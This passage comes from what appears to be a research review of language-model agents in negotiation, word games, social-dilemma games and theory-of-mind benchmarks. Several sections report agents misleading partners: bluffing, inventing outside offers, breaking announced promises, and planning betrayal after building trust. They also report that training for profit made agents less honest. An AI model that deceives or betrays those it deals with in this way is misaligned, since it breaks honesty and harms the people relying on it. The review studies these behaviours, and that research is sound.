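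When Qwen agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. Both sellers and buyers gained least when only they knew the other side's preferences. DeepSeek's sellers also conceded without compensation, but its buyers sometimes gained on their own priorities in the same offer.

These measures may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. A price cut automatically lowers the seller's own gain, and a concession counts as unreciprocated even if the partner reciprocates in its next offer. The own-gain formula also does not account for how much more one priority matters than another, so a seller who gives up a little on its third priority to gain the same amount on its first shows no gain.

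The final contracts avoid these problems and also suggest that sellers made concessions without being paid for them. When buyer and seller wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got nearly the same price as those who did not, differing by less than $1,000 on average. Sellers conceded these features even in the uninformed condition, so extra information cannot have been the original cause.

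Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this with a trade-plan template. Before each offer, both agents had to name a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that." Among informed Qwen agents, the no-deal rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and completed deals got no closer to Pareto efficiency. The rise is only 1.3 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the template helped. With DeepSeek-R1, the rate went from 11 to 13 per cent.

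In one exchange, two sensible plans clashed. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering to add accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. The template required each agent to plan one swap, but not to consider how its partner would reply. A different method is to have an agent simulate the other side before it makes an offer.

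### The pull of the opening price

In 123 negotiations over a Sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. This suggests that the two sides missed trades. When utilities are additive, an efficient deal gives nearly every term entirely to the side that cares relatively more about it, so how much each side cared about price should have had a large effect on the final price.

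Cosentino and colleagues interpret the pattern as anchoring, in which an early number pulls later ones towards it. The example offer of about $35,000 in the prompts may also have acted as an anchor. Researchers would have to randomize the opening offer to measure its own effect.

Real trades show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. A seller's agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 asked about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38. Sellers who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given, and the instructions had no significant effect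 once Anthropic accounted for those prices.

Anchoring may also explain why knowing a partner's reservation price can backfire. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models by having them bargain over cheap groceries, with price the only issue. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew its partner's reservation price, while the partner knew only a range for the other side's.

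Theory predicts that the informed side should take most of the gain. With all five models it got less than half.

| Model | Share for an informed seller | Share for an informed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.287 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.327 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side concedes towards its uninformed partner's extreme opening offer. One of their scenarios, the sale of a bag of rice, shows how this could happen. The seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the true limits are $1.65 and $2.55. An uninformed buyer might start at $1.20, the lowest price any seller could accept. An informed seller has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. If both concede at the same rate, they meet at $1.875,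 and the buyer gets 75 per cent of the gain. When both know the limits, or neither does, the same reasoning leads to an even split, which is roughly what the models did.

An informed seller in this position has judged the buyer's limit correctly but reacted badly to the buyer's offer. The buyer would still profit at $2.40, so the seller could hold out for that price instead of matching the buyer's concessions step by step.

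### Agents that did exploit what they knew

GPT-5 used similar information very well against the simulated partner in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the average share of the available gain that an agent won as the prompt included more information about the partner.

| What the agent knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The general rules of the partner's program | 0.610 | 0.165 |
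| Also its behaviour type, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its exact price limit | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-5 gained the most by far from learning its partner's limit. Knowing the partner's urgency and stance, which are closer to what people usually mean by understanding someone, helped much less. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could report the limit almost perfectly but won no more when it knew the limit than when it didn't. This is an extreme case of the belief-action gap. The model tended to open with a high demand and walk away as soon as the partner refused.

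Certainty about the partner's traits also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 did better than a computed reference strategy when it was given the partner's actual traits. When it was given only the correct probabilities for those traits, it closed just 1 per cent of the gap between its usual result and the reference strategy's. A strong model can therefore exploit a known fact about its partner but still gain little from the well-calibrated guess that is usually the most a real negotiator has.

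The simulated partner probably made exploitation easier. It never rejected an agent for being greedy, and it walked away only from offers beyond its limit. An agent that knew this limit could keep offering a price just inside it until the program accepted. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the partners were language models that made aggressive offers of their own, and the negotiation ended after six rounds. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the partner may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

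Neither study directly contradicts the car-sale results. Using one exact number takes much less planning than finding trades across ten terms from a rough list of priorities, and GPT-5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-R1. Nobody has yet repeated the ten-term experiment with a frontier model.

In a more realistic contract, private information helped some informed agents much more than others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the demand for a product and a seller who did not. The two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. When copies of the same model bargained, the informed buyer's average share of the gain was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents took about three rounds to agree, while equilibrium play would take 1.25. Under the researchers'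 assumed costs of delay, this wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain.

### Tone and bluffs

The way a partner talks can also lead an agent to misjudge how that partner will respond. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, all 13 models won less from partners whose messages gave clues to their stance than from similar partners whose messages did not. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure made their play erratic. When the researchers removed the partner's messages but kept its prices, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each gained 0.04 in their share of the gain from completed deals.

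The informed agents in the grocery experiments often tried to mislead their partners. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they misled more often than they lied. Their uninformed partners scored slightly above the midpoint for credulity but still got the larger share. Believing a bluff evidently did little harm as long as an agent kept making ambitious offers.

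Deception may still help an agent in some negotiations, despite these failed bluffs. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise their profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared models with human negotiators, found that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented outside offers. It also found that about 30 per cent of human strategies involved listening and asking about the other side's needs, compared with less than 5 per cent of the models' strategies. An agent that seldom asks about its partner's priorities has to infer them from offers alone.

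### Poor strategy or a tendency to please?

The sellers in the car experiment may have conceded because they were disposed to agree, not because they bargained badly. Companies train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, and every agent's prompt also included instructions to treat making a deal as important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. Informed agents also had the opposite instruction, to demand something in return for every concession. A seller that followed the general instructions over this specific one would have behaved much as these sellers did.

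Yet Qwen made offers in line with the other side's wishes only when it was selling. When it was buying, its offers went against the seller's wishes, which does not fit a general tendency to please. The model may have learned that salespeople should accommodate customers. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles.

Not all language models are weak sellers. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, 12 of 13 models won a larger share as sellers than as buyers. The accommodating behavior that Cosentino and colleagues saw in sellers may therefore be specific to car sales, to their prompts, or to the two models they tested.

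*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found a related habit when people and language models played the same game. The models made cautious proposals and accepted most of the offers they received. People made more demanding proposals, and, according to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), their partners rejected those proposals more often. Groups of people and groups of models earned similar totals, so comparing only the totals would miss the difference.

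### Whose limits does an agent get wrong?

Agents in simulated markets also make expensive mistakes about their own side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models from 2025 and earlier bargain over real products such as phones, cars and houses. Some buyers spent more than their budget, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, mid-range models in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest in none. An agent can make these errors without misreading its partner, and a simple check on its own profit would catch them.

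Buyers with large budgets also settled for smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with small budgets, although their prompts asked for the lowest price possible. The sellers did not know the budget, so the buyers' behaviour must have caused the difference. A shrewd seller could learn to infer the budget from such behaviour. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) calls it "preference leakage" when a shopping agent reveals what its user would pay without stating it.

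People may not notice when their agents bargain badly. In the two Project Deal markets that mixed models, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus or Haiku. Across all four of the project's markets, the same item sold for an average of $2.68 more when Opus sold it and $2.45 less when Opus bought it. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

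Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which language models acted as suppliers bargaining with human retailers. The models reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but their behaviour became stable only after they were given explicit guidance on the lowest profit they should accept.

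## What goes wrong when agents must interpret messages and clues?

In most of the games discussed so far, an agent had to infer its partner's plans from moves or offers. If the players can talk, a partner can announce its plan. But the sender may misjudge how the receiver will understand a message, and the receiver may misjudge what the sender meant or whether the sender was sincere.

Sincerity is most in doubt when messages are cheap talk, meaning that they can be sent without penalty and bind nobody. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) explain in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that, in economic theory, cheap talk can carry information when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned, but there are also equilibria in which it means nothing. Teammates who share a goal have no reason to deceive each other, so games between teams show misunderstanding separately from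 deception.

### Clues that suit only the sender

In Codenames, two teams of two share the same 25 words. Each team's spymaster knows which words belong to which team and gives a one-word clue with a number. Their teammate then tries to pick that many of the team's words. Codenames is not a mixed-motive game, because teammates have exactly the same goal and the two teams have opposite goals.

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competition between language-model agents, shows the board from a game where the Blue spymaster gave the clue "common 3". Blue's words included "society" and "history", which both fit the idea of something people have in common. But a teammate who doesn't share that association, and thinks of a common as a village green, might pick "town", which belonged to neither team.

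In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) measure an example of such a mismatch using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Among the nouns available as hints, "oil" is the 50th closest to "fire" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, but is not in the first 1,000 in Word2Vec, another widely used set. A sender that relies on GloVe could reasonably use "oil" to hint at "fire", but a receiver that relies on Word2Vec might well connect it with something else.

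### Hints that a rival can overhear

In Decrypto, the game behind Lupu and colleagues' benchmark, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve does not know. Each turn, Alice gets a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives one hint for each digit's keyword. Bob and Eve both see the hints and guess the code, and then everyone learns the answer. Alice and Bob lose once Bob has guessed wrong twice or Eve has guessed right twice. They win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints must be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, much as players in The Chameleon had to avoid giving away the secret word.

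Lupu and colleagues show that Bob has to think about Eve as well as Alice. Let *L*(*m*) be the probability of code *m* on a literal reading of the hints, and *E*(*m*) the probability that Eve would guess *m*. Alice avoids hints that would lead Eve to the right code, so Bob should weight each code by

*L*(*m*)ᵃ × (1 − *E*(*m*))ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are larger when a misunderstanding or an interception would do more damage. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and the hints fit two codes equally well. From earlier hints, Eve would guess the first code with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so Bob should give the second code a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. To do this, he needs order-2 theory of mind, because he has to model Alice's model of Eve.

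The researchers recorded ten games in which Llama 3.1 70B played Eve against pairs of people. They then replayed these games with other players as Bob, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses. Because a second wrong guess ends the game, Bob can make at most 20 wrong guesses across the ten games.

| Player in Bob's place | Games won (%) | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 16.7 | 12.7 |
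| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 18.7 |
| GloVe program | 0 | 20 |
| Word2Vec program | 0 | 20 |

The last two players are simple programs that match each hint to the keyword with the closest embedding. When these programs played both Alice and Bob, they did better than any pair of language models tested. They succeeded because they were built to use the same method, but they failed completely with people's hints.

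There were only ten games, and the replay favours the human Bobs because the human Alices wrote their hints for another person and could adjust to that person's mistakes, but not to a model's. Still, most of the models did far worse than the human Bobs. The models did better as eavesdroppers. With DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Eve, the human pairs would have won only 20 per cent of their games. Eve can compare each new hint with earlier hints for the same digit, so she depends less on sharing Alice's associations.

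Lupu and colleagues found that pairing two copies of one language model as Alice and Bob gave no advantage over mixed pairs. An advantage would be expected because each copy could use its own reading of the hint to predict its partner's.

### What does the eavesdropper know?

To test perspective-taking, the researchers asked models playing Alice, right after they gave their hints, to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed correctly on about 52 per cent of turns. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would guess correctly on nearly every turn, including the first, when she had no earlier hints and 24 codes were possible. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords did not help.

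Accuracy alone would hide this failure. Alice would be right about 52 per cent of the time if she always predicted that Eve would guess the true code. Llama had the lowest accuracy, although it was the only model to recognise that Eve would be guessing blindly on the first turn.

Lupu and colleagues see a second failure here, because Alice should choose different hints if she expects Eve to guess the code. Failing to do so would be a belief-action gap. However, Alice's prediction came from a separate prompt, and Riemer and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiments showed that such answers can differ from the estimate a model uses when it plays.

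The false-belief test is harder to interpret. A model playing Eve first guessed the keywords. The researchers then told it the real ones and asked what a second eavesdropper, who had not been told, would think they were. Most models took into account that the second eavesdropper would not know the real keywords. A stricter standard required the model to repeat its own earlier wrong guess, and no model did so more than 10 per cent of the time. But a second eavesdropper could easily make a different wrong guess, so failing the stricter test is weak evidence of poor theory of mind.

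The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer ones were not always better. Llama 3.1 70B slightly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on the easier version of the false-belief test.

### When a broken rule decides the game

An agent can lose a communication game without misjudging anyone. The MindGames competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, shows how often this happens. It drew 944 agents from 76 teams, who played 29,571 games. Besides Codenames, there were three games:

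- Colonel Blotto, a competitive game in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields;
- Secret Mafia, in which two of six players are secretly mafia and kill someone each night, while by day all the survivors discuss and vote on whom to eliminate;
- a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a round of messages before each move, the only mixed-motive game of the four.

The table shows the percentage of games in which at least one player broke a rule or gave an unusable answer.

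| Game | Open stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Codenames | 85.4 | 38.6 |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9 | 50.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 |

All 339 errors recorded in the final stage of Codenames were illegal clues, which revealed a hidden word outright and ended the game at once. An agent that gives such a clue breaks the rules but hardly misjudges its teammate, who would have understood the clue. Another player's illegal clue ended 34 of the 69 games played by the small-model agent with the best overall record. Wins and losses in Codenames therefore reflect both obedience to the rules and skill at judging how a teammate will read a clue.

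The Secret Mafia rankings are even harder to interpret. The top agent in the division for small models won 73 per cent of its 130 games. It made an error in only four of them, but at least one other player made an error in 129, and 61 games ended in another player's forfeit. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, which left agents little chance to detect a liar. Wang, Thöni and colleagues call this problem an error-survival confound, because an agent can rise in the rankings by staying in the game while others drop out.

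A few unreliable agents can distort the results for everyone in a small pool. The fifth-ranked agent in the same division made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Wang, Thöni and colleagues suggest treating a ranking as a measure of survival when more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the games that stop early typically end before reaching half their expected length.

Some mistakes in Secret Mafia concern what other players know. One team's simplest agent often revealed its role in public statements when it played as mafia. Other mistakes concern the state of the game, as when agents tried to protect players who had already been eliminated.

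### Why the winners relied on ordinary code

Language models make mistakes on tasks that ordinary code does reliably, such as checking that troop numbers add up or remembering who has been eliminated. This helps explain why eight of the twelve entries that finished in the top three of their division checked or restricted the format of their agent's answers. One team's agent wrote and ran code to test its Codenames clues against the opposing team's words. The three leading Secret Mafia entries in the unrestricted division all kept an explicit record of the game.

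The team whose agent had leaked its role solved the problem by having the model write its private reasoning separately from its public statement and publishing only the statement. After that, the agent kept its secret, but this does not show that it had become better at judging what the other players knew.

Adding structure to an agent did not always help. One small Secret Mafia agent won 25 per cent of its developers' test games. When the developers added a memory and a step in which the agent wrote down a guess about each player's role, it won only 16.7 per cent. After training on games played by a stronger model, the same design won 45 per cent. The agent evidently had to learn how to use its written guesses.

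Training could also replace much of this scaffolding. The team In2AI trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful play. Its agent came first in both divisions across Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma, ahead of agents that used GPT-5. During training, a program checked every move and recorded which player had broken a rule, so the agent learned, in part, to play legally.

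### Promises and a prize for first place

In the competition's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Each pair had the same payoffs as in the DeepSeek experiment (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defected, 5 for the defector and 0 for the player who cooperated). After five rounds, only the player or players with the highest total won.

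This prize rule makes betrayal more tempting. If all three players cooperate throughout, each finishes with 30 points and all win. If one defects against both others in the last round, it finishes with 34 points to their 27, and they lose. But defecting from the start can backfire. If the other two cooperate with each other and defect against the defector, they each earn 4 points a round while the defector earns 2. An agent planning a betrayal therefore needs to gain its partners' trust first.

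One team instructed its GPT-5 agent to build trust by cooperating early and then to defect. Its two main entries won 69 and 86 per cent of their dilemma games. The team's small fine-tuned agent tended to defect constantly and won only 1.9 per cent of 257 games. The two kinds of agent used very different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strategy.

These betrayals followed from the prompt and the prize rule, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would treat a promise under other conditions. Wang, Thöni and colleagues did not count how many promises the agents kept or how often their partners believed them. The absence of errors is also misleading because the software replaced every unusable move with cooperation. An agent that promised to cooperate and then produced gibberish would have appeared to keep its word.

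### Do agents keep their word?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models break promises. They told each of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, what it had "publicly announced" in a one-shot game and what the other players had announced. The models then chose moves that contradicted their own announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

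The models did not choose these promises. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible player would make, and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout. The models broke their promises in 72.9 per cent of cases where doing so would help them without hurting the group, and in 38.4 per cent of cases where it would help them at the group's expense. Most models' explanations usually did not acknowledge the broken promise, but the prompt had asked only for brief reasoning.

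Distrust can also lead a player to break a promise. Shi and colleagues classify each broken promise by the effect it would have if everyone else kept their word. In one of their games, Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If all five players announce 5 and one then chooses 0, that player appears by this measure to harm both itself and the group, because everyone would have earned 5 points if all had kept their word.

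But if one of the others drops to 0, a player who keeps its word loses 10 points. Keeping it is the best response only if the probability *p* that all the others keep theirs satisfies 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. If each of the four others is 90 per cent reliable, independently, that probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is just too low, so a player with that belief should break its promise even though it trusts each partner individually.

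*When Agents Lie*, a second paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, made public announcements in turn, and then chose their moves. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. None was consistently honest or dishonest. When all five agents were Claude, they broke no promises in Weakest Link but broke 61.9 per cent of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which at least one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one.

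In the groups that broke the most promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. But GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Once an agent hears someone else volunteer, it no longer needs to, so these unplanned breaches may be a sensible response to new information.

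### Who believes a promise?

The Diner's Dilemma shows why a count of broken promises is a poor measure of selfishness. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment but only 1.2 to the diner's own share of the bill, so in a single round it is the best choice whatever the diner believes the others will order. But if everyone orders it, each diner earns 2 points instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

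GPT-5.2 agents broke their word 96.7 per cent of the time by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Llama agents broke theirs 98.4 per cent of the time, but by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and each earned almost the full 3 points.

Llama did badly when the researchers mixed the models. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others promise to, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding.

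The payoffs suggest a more complicated explanation. If the other four agents always order the expensive dish, the Llama agent earns −1.8 when it orders the cheap dish and 2 when it doesn't. Average payoffs of 0.82 and 0.02 therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 and 52 per cent of rounds, respectively. The other agents' payoffs match these figures. Yet in all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one nearly every time. Llama cannot simply have been copying announcements, and it may also have responded to its partners' previous orders.

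Misplaced trust alone can't explain the loss, because a selfish diner who believes that everyone else will order the cheap dish still does best in that round by ordering the expensive one. Llama must also have been inclined to return the cooperation it expected, or have misunderstood the payoffs. Its disadvantage lasted through all ten rounds, even though after every round the agents saw who had broken their word and rated how much they trusted each player.

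*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that repeated talk can let agents learn whose word is reliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude did this when they played the Diner's Dilemma together. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Although they had learned to predict each other, they still did not cooperate, so their payoffs stayed at 2 points.

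### Can talk help without informing anyone?

Non-binding messages can also improve play. Lorè and colleagues had four small models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) play four ten-round games, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents changed their move between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages also made mutual cooperation more common in all four games and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round.

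Part of this improvement reflects how badly two of the models, Qwen and Granite, played without messages. They usually switched moves every round, often in step with their partner, so both players cooperated in one round and defected in the next.

Writing or reading a message may have helped by making the model more consistent, rather than by telling agents about their partners. In Harmony, one of the games, an agent needs no information about its partner because cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does, yet messages still reduced switching by 43.5 percentage points.

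### Whole conversations

The Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, tested agents in longer conversations with mixed motives. In one setting, workers decide whether to strike. A strike can raise everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each worker loses pay by striking, so a worker has to persuade the others and judge whether they mean what they say. The other settings involved friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over prices, villages forming an alliance against raiders, and contestants talking before games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams designed their agents without knowing the exact test scenarios or all the partners, and every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024.

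*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports an average score of 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the contest organisers called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. A requirement for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

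These low scores are not clear evidence that agents misread their partners. There were only 14 test scenarios, and most had several labels, so the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from everything else in a scenario. Smith and colleagues also found agents that lost track of their goals, acted selfishly or produced meaningless text. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so they may have fitted their designs too closely to the scenarios they practised on.

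## Do theory-of-mind benchmarks predict success with a partner?

An agent can do badly in a game for many reasons besides misreading its partner. Theory-of-mind benchmarks avoid this problem by using direct questions about what someone knows, believes or intends. They are also cheaper to run than most games. But they only help people choose between agents if models that answer well also do well with partners.

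### The false-belief test

Most of these benchmarks descend from the false-belief test, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to study children. In one version, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The child knows what is in the bag and has to say what the character thinks is in it. The right answer is chocolate, and a child who says popcorn has confused their own knowledge with the character's. The belief has to be false because otherwise the child could answer correctly by naming the contents.

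The test is a short story followed by a question, so researchers could give it to a language model almost unchanged. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early results. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In one, a bag of popcorn was transparent, so the character could see what was inside and had no false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed the altered ones.

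Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini on the Sally-Anne test and a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. All got full marks on both, except Grok 3 mini on the harder version.

De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new test items based on Ullman's changes. Claude got full marks on ten of them when it reasoned before answering and on four when it did not. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and it corrected itself only when asked why.

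On four of the 14 items, every model scored zero, except that GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower had been on top of the chest, so Adu would see as soon as he or she entered the room that it was gone. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude may also have recognised a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer.

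If nearly every strong model gets full marks on the basic test, the scores cannot explain or predict differences in how well those models negotiate.

### What prediction requires

Suppose researchers give several models a theory-of-mind test and then have them play games with partners. A positive correlation between test scores and payoffs would not be enough, because a more capable model will probably do better at both. The more useful figure is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely scores and payoffs are related among models of equal general ability. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between them, and general ability has the same correlation *g* with each, the partial correlation is

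(*r* − *g*²) / (1 − *g*²).

For example, if *r* is 0.76 and *g* is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.63, so the test is informative. If *g* is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.14, so a general benchmark would predict payoffs almost as well.

With fewer models, a correlation also has to be larger to be statistically distinguishable from zero. At the usual 5 per cent level, it has to exceed about 0.75 with seven models and 0.53 with 14.

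The test should also be separate from the game it is meant to predict, and the agents should play with partners other than copies of themselves. In a mixed-motive game, researchers need to know what each agent is trying to achieve, because a generous agent may earn less than a selfish one that understands its partner equally well. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Understanding hints in Hanabi

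The strongest positive result comes from Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to play each colour in ascending order. They can give a limited number of hints, each telling a teammate the colour or number of some cards. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play 30 to 50 five-player games each, apparently with copies of themselves.

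Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and a prediction of how its teammate would interpret the hint. The teammate then wrote down its interpretation. Another language model scored how well the interpretation matched the reason (the first-order score) and the prediction (the second-order score). Across the 14 models, success in the game correlated with the first-order score at 0.76 and with the second-order score at 0.58.

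Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. With so few models, the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

Liang and colleagues also did not control for general ability, and some of their results suggest that it matters. Llama-3.1-70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B had almost identical first-order scores, 72.5 and 72.6 out of 100. Yet Llama's teams averaged 4.1 points out of 100 in the game, while Qwen's averaged 19.6. Llama's games lasted an average of 12 rounds and Qwen's 26, probably because Llama's teams played too many wrong cards, which ends the game early.

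The theory-of-mind scores also come from the same games as the results they are meant to predict. A clear hint is easier to interpret and helps the team win, so the scores and results are almost bound to correlate somewhat. The study shows that teams do better at Hanabi when their members understand each other's hints, but not that a separate set of questions would have identified those teams in advance.

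### Answering questions and acting on the same tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test what models could report about a partner and how well they could work with one. Teams of agents, usually two or three, work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A team might have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet when only one agent knows which cabinet that is. At the end, the researchers ask each agent about a teammate's knowledge, such as whether the teammate thinks the fridge is open. Half of the 300 tasks are cooperative, and the other half are mixed-motive because the agents also have private goals.

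On the harder of two sets of tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45.0 per cent on the belief questions but completed an average of only 5.2 per cent of the tasks in single tries. The gap is also large under a stricter measure, which counts only success in all three tries. By that measure, the models passed the belief questions on 16.4 per cent of tasks, and none of them completed any task. Comparing the 45.0 per cent average with the zero would exaggerate the gap, because the zero comes from the stricter measure.

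On the standard set, however, the average gap disappears. The table gives success rates in single tries, in per cent.

| Model | Belief questions, standard | Tasks, standard | Belief questions, hard | Tasks, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 27.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini Flash | 27.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
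| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.7 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 36.7 | 8.3 |
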